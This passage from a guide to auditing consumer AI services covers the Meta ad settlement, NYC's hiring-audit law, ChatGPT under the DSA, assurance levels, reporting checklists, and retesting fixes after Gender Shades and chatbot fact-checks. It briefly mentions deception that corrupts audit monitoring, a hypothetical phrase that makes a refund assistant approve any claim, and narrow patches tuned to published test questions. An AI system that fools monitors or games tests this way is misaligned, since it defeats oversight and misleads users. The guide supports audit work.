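The results for race are less reliable than those for gender. The AI grader's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.86 for gender, but only 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white names and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The test also changed only the name, so it would miss any gap in the answers that results from women and men asking about different things or writing differently.

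Outsiders can't repeat the study because the chats are private. OpenAI did publish instructions for adding a name in a user profile through the API. But in GPT-4o mini, stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from a profile, so an outsider using the profile method would probably have underestimated them.

The study covers models from 2024, so its figures can't be carried over to today's ChatGPT. OpenAI also used real traffic to estimate political bias in its 2025 evaluation. In both cases, OpenAI chose the sample, the measure and the grader. An auditor with inside access could check such results by drawing a new random sample of chats and having people grade some of the answers.

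### Checking Meta's housing advertisements

An outside reviewer who receives only a company's figures may be able to check little more than the arithmetic. In 2022 Meta reached a court-supervised settlement in a US Justice Department case about discrimination in housing ads. Meta's software can show an ad mostly to one group even if the advertiser has chosen a neutral audience. The company agreed to reduce such imbalances and built software that raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for different users.

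The settlement compares each group's share of an ad's views, $D_g$, with its share of all ad views among the people eligible to see that ad, $E_g$. The *variance*, which is not the usual statistical variance, is

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|$$

If men and women should each get 50% of an ad's views but get 40% and 60%, the variance is 10%. Among ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of ads when measured by gender and 81.0% when measured by race. It estimated race from surnames and postal codes.

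*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the checking worked. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months Meta sent Guidehouse view counts for each ad, broken down by group, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance and the share of ads that met the target. It could catch a mistake in Meta's calculations this way, but it would have had trouble spotting false counts because it couldn't compare them with Meta's internal data and ran no test ads.

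The measure also had gaps. Suppose 500 men each see an ad once and 100 women each see it five times. Each group accounts for 500 views, so the variance is zero, even though the ad has reached five times as many men as women. The measure also counted every ad equally, regardless of its views. If 92 ads with 1,000 views each meet the target and 8 ads with a million views each don't, Meta passes the gender test even though the failing ads account for almost 99% of the views.

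Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside, using only the tools available to any advertiser. They ran the same real ads with and without Meta's adjustments. The adjustments reduced the variance, but the ads reached fewer people for the same money. Guidehouse could not have found this because Meta gave it no information about costs. When the researchers instead divided an ad's budget between groups, the ad reached more people in every group than with Meta's method, at a lower cost.

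Imana and colleagues, working from outside, learned more than the official reviewer, Guidehouse, which complicates the argument over black-box access. Guidehouse had data they lacked, but they could choose their own test.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers tools that employers use to screen people for jobs or promotions. It doesn't apply to a shopping assistant, but it shows what can go wrong with compulsory audits.

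The audits compare selection rates by race and gender. They don't cover age or disability, and they don't measure how often a tool rejects a qualified applicant. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and some employers say theirs don't. If a company's website has no audit, an applicant can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, considers itself exempt or doesn't use such a tool.

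In an audit published in December 2025, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's consumer agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An agency that relies on complaints will miss such cases, because applicants seldom know that software has screened them.

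The city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* described tougher enforcement by the agency, with more money and staff, but this change was not specific to hiring tools.

### The EU's rules now reach ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the *systemic risks* of their services, such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Each company must also pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first AI chatbot in this category (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).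 The extra duties apply from January 2027. The first platforms took over a year to publish their audits, so ChatGPT's may not appear until 2028.

It isn't settled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, while many conversations involve no search. The paper argues that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Otherwise, the rules might cover a wrong deadline that ChatGPT gave after searching the web, but not one it gave without searching.

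Vetted researchers may request internal data to study systemic risks, and others may ask for publicly accessible data. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is using the first route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Publicly accessible data may be of little use for studying chatbots, because most conversations are private.

The first route has limits too. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) points out that researchers don't fully know what data the platforms hold, which makes it hard to request the right data. A researcher who suspects discrimination against a group of users could probably present it as a risk to fundamental rights. A request about ordinary mistakes in answers about broadband prices would be harder to justify.

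| Regime | What the auditor sees | Who chooses and pays | What becomes public | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring law | Selection data, usually from the employer or the tool's maker | The employer or the maker | A summary of the results | Fines for a missing audit, but no required ratio |
| Meta settlement | View counts for each ad | Meta, with the Justice Department's consent | Compliance reports | The department can return to court |
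| DSA audit | The data and premises needed for the audit | The platform | The report, with redactions | The company must respond; the Commission can impose fines |
| DSA research | Data approved for a study, or public data | Researchers choose the topic and find the money | The researchers' findings | The Commission can fine a platform that withholds data |

Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's yearly worldwide turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*. DSA auditors have the broadest access of the hired auditors in the table, but readers of their reports may see less. For example, the accounting firm EY's audit of Pinterest is public only in redacted form.

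The EU's AI Act relies less on outside auditors. Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with an AI. Stricter duties cover high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but generally not shopping assistants. For most high-risk uses, the company assesses its own compliance. The original law applied the stricter duties from the same date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so anyone planning an audit should check the current text.

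### Does supplied data match what users see?

A right to data is of little use if the data leaves out much of what users saw. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, checked whether TikTok and Instagram data had such gaps. They ran an invented account on each platform during an election campaign and saved over 4,000 posts as the platforms recommended them. Then they looked for the same posts through the APIs that the platforms offer researchers.

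The researchers could get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram ones. The Instagram figure is out of date because it reflects a rule that gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the minimum to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The 100-follower minimum would exclude only about 2.5% of the posts in the study.

Even for available posts, much of the accompanying information was missing. For one Instagram post, researchers could get 100 pieces of information, while the browser received 236. The missing information seemed to include content warnings, fact-checking labels and signs that Instagram had restricted a post's reach. For TikTok, the study relies on a 2023 comparison in which researchers got 32 pieces of information and the website received 186.

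Deleted posts can distort results more subtly. When Bekavac and Mayer rechecked the TikTok posts in March 2025, only 54% of the political ones were still online, compared with 79% of the others. If 200 of 1,000 recommended posts were political, about 107 of those and 633 of the others would remain, so a researcher who collected the posts later would measure the political share as 14.5% instead of 20%. Both platforms also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that have disappeared.

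The study used only one account on each platform, and both accounts sought out political content, so the percentages may differ for other users. But an auditor can use the same method to check a chatbot company's logs. The auditor could hold 300 conversations from ordinary accounts, without telling the company which, and later look for them in the logs it supplies. If all 300 appear unchanged, the company is probably losing less than 1% of such conversations. If 60 are missing, the auditor should find out why before calculating any error rate.

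### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much of it rests on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI companies:

| Level | Typical time and access | Rough cost | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with filters on or off | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
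| 2, moderate | Months; logs, incident records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Faults in parts the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; white-box access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Unknown methods of evasion |

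The group describes the cost estimates as very uncertain. In January 2026, it considered only the first level achievable immediately. It recommended that level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The levels are meant for safety and security, including harmful errors such as false medical information, but several of the methods would also suit an audit of bias. At the second level, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that they are examining the model customers use. For the tenant chatbot, they could rerun the company's Spanish tests and look for any unfavourable results the company left out.

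The ranking applies less well to consumer audits. A safety auditor may want to know whether a model can ever help with a cyberattack, so access to versions without filters is valuable. An auditor measuring how often a service gives wrong deadlines needs to ask typical questions and use the service as customers get it. A level 1 audit through the API could miss a fault in the app that a consumer group would find by testing it on ten phones. White-box access wouldn't help an auditor find errors in other languages if every test question were in English.

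The price is also too high for many consumer services. A shop with a refund assistant won't spend $300,000 on an audit, but it could give an auditor a random sample of decisions, the filter logs and a test version for a few days. The auditor could still follow the proposal's main idea and state which facts they had checked and which they had taken from the company.

### Who should pay the auditor?

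There are good reasons for a company to pay for its own audit. It has the money, and a contract can give an auditor access to confidential logs without a new law. Its engineers can also start fixing problems before the findings are public. If charities or taxpayers had to pay, many services would probably never get an audit.

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Suppose one audit firm fails 30% of the services it examines and another fails 5% of similar services. If companies move to the second firm, more services will pass even though none has improved. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this risk to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. A fixed fee doesn't remove the risk, because the auditor may still hope for future work or access.

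The group suggests that auditors disclose their financial ties, that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. It also suggests standard contracts, which would make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and an oversight body that could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose clients all pay equal fees needs at least seven to stay below 15%, which is hard when only a few companies build the most advanced models.

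Someone else could also pay for the audits. The proposal discusses insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry, but recommends none of them yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. It favours examining insurers closely because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. That argument is weaker for bias and everyday errors. A tenant who loses a small deposit will rarely sue, so the error usually costs the insurer nothing. A regulator's fund could cover such harms if the regulator had enough staff to supervise the work, which New York City's agency apparently did not.

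Guidehouse's main problem was that it couldn't check Meta's counts, and a different payer wouldn't have solved that. A regulator that appoints an auditor should also give the auditor the right to draw its own samples and run its own tests.

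## Reporting the findings and checking the repair

Readers can judge an auditor's figures only if the report explains how the auditor got them, and many reports don't. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 137 early studies of health advice from chatbots. Fewer than 40% gave basic details such as the date of the queries, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts. In response, Huo and colleagues developed CHART, a 12-item checklist, after 531 clinicians, researchers, editors, patients and others had rated candidate items.

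### What a report must contain

Most of CHART would suit any consumer chatbot. In a report on the tenant chatbot, the main entries might be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Service and version | Free web version; the site names no model |
| Dates and place | October 5–9, 2026, from Columbus, Ohio |
| Route | The website, through an automated browser |
| Account settings | Four new accounts, with memory off and web search on |
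| Questions | 400 about deposits, drawn at random from a legal-aid charity's list; full text in both languages in an appendix |
| Trials | One per question in each language, always in a new chat; the program resent 11 failed requests |
| Grading | Answer key based on state law; two bilingual graders per answer; kappa of 0.84 before discussion |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals, calculated from the pairs |
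| Not tested | Other topics, paying customers, memory, the phone app |

The version is often the hardest entry to fill in. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API in *Silent Updates*. All nine had dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a name that stays fixed to one version. The name "deepseek-chat" has been in use since May 2024, but the model behind it has changed several times. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests is the one the company evaluated for safety. An auditor should therefore record the exact model name and time for every answer and keep the full text, so others can compare it with later answers.

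*Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that reports also state who the auditors were, what access, time and money they had, whether anyone independent reviewed the methods, and when the findings will be out of date. The tenant report might say that its figures expire after three months, or sooner if the company announces a new model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, however, companies' own accounts of outside audits frequently mention the evaluators without naming them and give little detail about the methods.

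### An overclaimed finding, rewritten

Suppose the chatbot got the deadline wrong in both languages for 24 of the 400 questions, only in English for 16 and only in Spanish for 36. A press release might say:

> The chatbot discriminates against Spanish speakers, who are 50% more likely to get wrong legal advice.

The results support a narrower statement:

> From October 5 to 9, 2026, the free web version gave a wrong deadline in 15% of answers to 400 Spanish questions about deposits, compared with 10% for the same questions in English. The gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 8.5, so it may be smaller than the 3 points the auditor had chosen in advance as important. The test did not cover other topics or paying customers, and it does not show what causes the gap.

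The 50% figure is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't show that most answers were right in both languages. "Legal advice" covers far more than deposits, and many Spanish speakers write to chatbots in English. McNemar's statistic is 7.7, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the auditor would need more questions to confirm the original claim that it is at least 3 points.

*A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* advice is a good example of stating limits. It put 61 questions to five chatbots and specifies that it didn't assess diagnosis, whether patients understood the answers, or their health outcomes.

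### When to tell the company first

Security researchers usually report a flaw to the company privately and publish it after a set period. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did much the same with Gender Shades, their audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. On December 19, 2017, they sent the paper, with the companies' names removed, to IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company behind Face++. The results became public seven weeks later, with the companies named.

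How much notice an auditor should give a company before publishing depends on who could use the information. If a certain phrase makes a refund assistant approve any claim, publishing it at once would invite fraud, so the auditor should give the company time to fix the fault, but set a limit. If an assistant is giving tenants wrong deadlines, they can protect themselves as soon as they know, and a few days' notice is enough for the company to check the facts.

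The auditor should finish collecting answers before contacting the company, which might otherwise change the service halfway through the test. If the company repairs the fault before publication, the report should include both the original result and the new one. When Buolamwini presented Gender Shades, she also showed results that IBM had supplied for its updated software.

### Answering objections

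IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the Gender Shades test, while outside researchers later measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only results that its software gave a confidence score above 99%, and the researchers had counted every result. Both figures can be correct, but a customer who uses every result will see an error rate closer to 16.97%. An auditor who gets a figure like IBM's from a company should publish it alongside the audit's own figure and ask how many cases the company left out.

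The AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times and found that about 91% were correct. It used SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 hard factual questions written by OpenAI. Google said the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. It argued that people don't search for such things and that some of SimpleQA's official answers are wrong, and it preferred a smaller set that it had checked itself.

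Oumi replied in Webb (2026), *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, that Google's models score within about 3% of each other on the two sets. That is only a partial answer, because 3 points would be a third of a 9% error rate, and it doesn't address the complaint about what people search for. Oumi's 91% is a result for hard trivia, so nobody can use it to calculate how many wrong answers Google gives its users each day.

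Some objections call for another test. If the company says the auditor used the wrong route, as Anthropic did in the dispute over election answers, the auditor can repeat some of the questions by the other route. If the company says it has already fixed the fault, the auditor has to test the repair.

### Testing the repair

The first step in checking a repair is to repeat the old questions with the same route, settings and grading rules. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) describes a study in which practitioners wanted to save each successful attack on a system so they could rerun it after a repair.

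The auditor should repeat all the questions, including those that the service answered correctly. Suppose the service answered 150 of 1,000 questions wrong, and would answer each of those wrong again 80% of the time. If the auditor repeats only those 150, the service will answer about 30 correctly even if the company has changed nothing.

Old questions can't show whether the repair works for anyone else, so the auditor also needs new ones of the same kind. Suppose the auditor draws 2,000 Spanish questions about deposits at random from one list, then randomly picks 1,000 of them to ask and publish. The chatbot gets 150 wrong, refuses 20 and answers 830 correctly. After the company announces a repair, the auditor repeats the published questions and asks the other 1,000 for the first time. Three possible results are:

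| | Narrow patch | More refusals | Real repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published questions: wrong | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Unseen questions: wrong | 140 | 60 | 50 |
| Unseen questions: refused | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| Unseen questions: right | 840 | 540 | 930 |

With the narrow patch, the error rate on the published questions falls from 15% to 1%. On the unseen questions it falls by only one point, to 14%, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the patch has probably removed no more than 4 of the original 15 points. The company's engineers may have caused this gap without intending to cheat, by adding the right answers from the auditor's appendix to the pages that the chatbot searches.

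With more refusals, the error rate falls to 6% on both sets. But the share of tenants who get a right answer drops from 83% to 54%, so many are worse off. The auditor should therefore report wrong, refused and right answers separately. The auditor could also repeat the English questions and some Spanish ones on other subjects, to check whether the repair has made those answers worse.

Questions count as unseen only if nobody has sent them to the service, because the company can find earlier ones in its logs. Each retest therefore uses up a batch of questions. An auditor who expects to test four times should set aside four batches at the start and publish a digital fingerprint of each file, so readers can later check that the auditor didn't swap in harder questions. Full Fact has published the 22 questions from the first report on its daily benchmark, along with its own answers, so others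 can repeat the test. Later reports will need new questions to show whether the chatbots have improved more generally.

A repair may also not last. OpenAI retired the personality that encouraged the goblins, but they returned in its next model. The auditor should test again after a few months and whenever the company releases a new model. Getting permission in advance may be wise, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation.

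### Google's answers about liver tests

Google seems to have made a narrow repair in January 2026, after the Guardian reported that AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. Someone with an abnormal result could have concluded that they were healthy. Google removed the overviews for searches such as "what is the normal range for liver function tests". According to Storyboard18, the Guardian then found that searching for the same information with "lft reference range" could still produce an overview.

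Several hours after the Guardian published this, the reworded searches no longer produced overviews either. By then those wordings were public too, so the check couldn't show whether a third wording would still have produced one. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that Google told the Guardian it doesn't comment on individual removals but acts when overviews lack context. Removing a dangerous answer is the safest quick response, but it leaves the patient without a correct range. Google also still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its search chatbot, which would need its own test.

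### Gender Shades and the companies it didn't name

Some audits lead a company to drop a practice, as Instacart did with its price tests. The best-known evidence that an audit can improve a product comes from Gender Shades. In May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested the three companies' software on photographs of members of parliament from several countries and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates, in percentage points.

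| Company | In the first audit? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5 |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, but neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. Their overall error rates, 8.7% and 6.6%, were about the same as those of the named companies a year earlier.

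The comparison suggests that publicity led to the improvements, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. The retest also used the same photographs. The researchers hadn't given them to the companies, but a company could have rebuilt the set from information in the original paper and tuned its software to it. Testing with new faces would have shown whether any company had done this.

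The improvement also did not extend to all facial recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

In June 2020, during protests over police violence, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to US police. Amazon initially paused sales for one year and later extended the pause indefinitely. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guesses gender. By then the companies were under pressure from much more than one audit.

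### Before and after a fact check

Full Fact (2026) tested whether chatbots stop repeating a falsehood once a correction is online. It asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini about false claims and misleading images before and after it published articles about them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months.

Before the articles appeared, ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini versions described an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. Both Gemini versions still did so afterwards. Three models had also described a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real, but only Grok continued to do so. Full Fact lists seven errors by individual models after publication, six of which repeated earlier mistakes. The new error was Grok's incorrect answer that Zohran Mamdani was not mayor of New York. OpenAI and Google responded to the findings, but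 X did not.

Most of the earlier errors are missing from the later list, which is encouraging but doesn't mean the companies repaired anything. A chatbot with web search may simply have found Full Fact's article. Some errors would also have disappeared by chance. Full Fact could estimate how many by asking each question twice before publishing. To find out whether the chatbots have got better at recognising fakes, it would have to use pictures that no fact checker has written about.

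### Other repeated audits

Oumi asked Google the same questions in late 2025 and early 2026, before and after Google moved AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. It got usable results in both rounds for 158 questions. Wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, a drop of about eight answers that may be due to chance. But the share of answers that were correct but made at least one claim the cited pages didn't support rose from 37% to 56%, too large a change for chance to explain.

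An auditor who counted only wrong answers would have missed this. Gemini 3 doesn't necessarily invent more, though, because longer overviews contain more claims that could lack support. Oumi also judged support with its own AI grader, and the check it describes covered only 25 accurate overviews.

NewsGuard's repeated audit found that an AI service can get worse by declining fewer questions. Ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18% of cases in August 2024 and 35% a year later, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). By 2025 the chatbots no longer declined any of NewsGuard's prompts. During that year, companies had given their chatbots web search and made them decline fewer questions, changes that also made some answers more useful, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

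Part of the doubling may therefore come from questions that the chatbots would once have refused. For example, if they had declined 30 of every 100 prompts in 2024 and answered 18 falsely, 26% of the answers they gave would have been false, and the rise to 35% would look much smaller. The two audits also didn't use a fixed set of questions, because they took the false claims from current news.

Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that, in a newer test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, while AI summaries in search results did worse. Chatbots may have improved since 2025, or foreign propaganda may be easier to recognise than the false claims in the earlier audits. Testing today's chatbots with the 2025 prompts and new prompts of the same kind would help to distinguish between these explanations.
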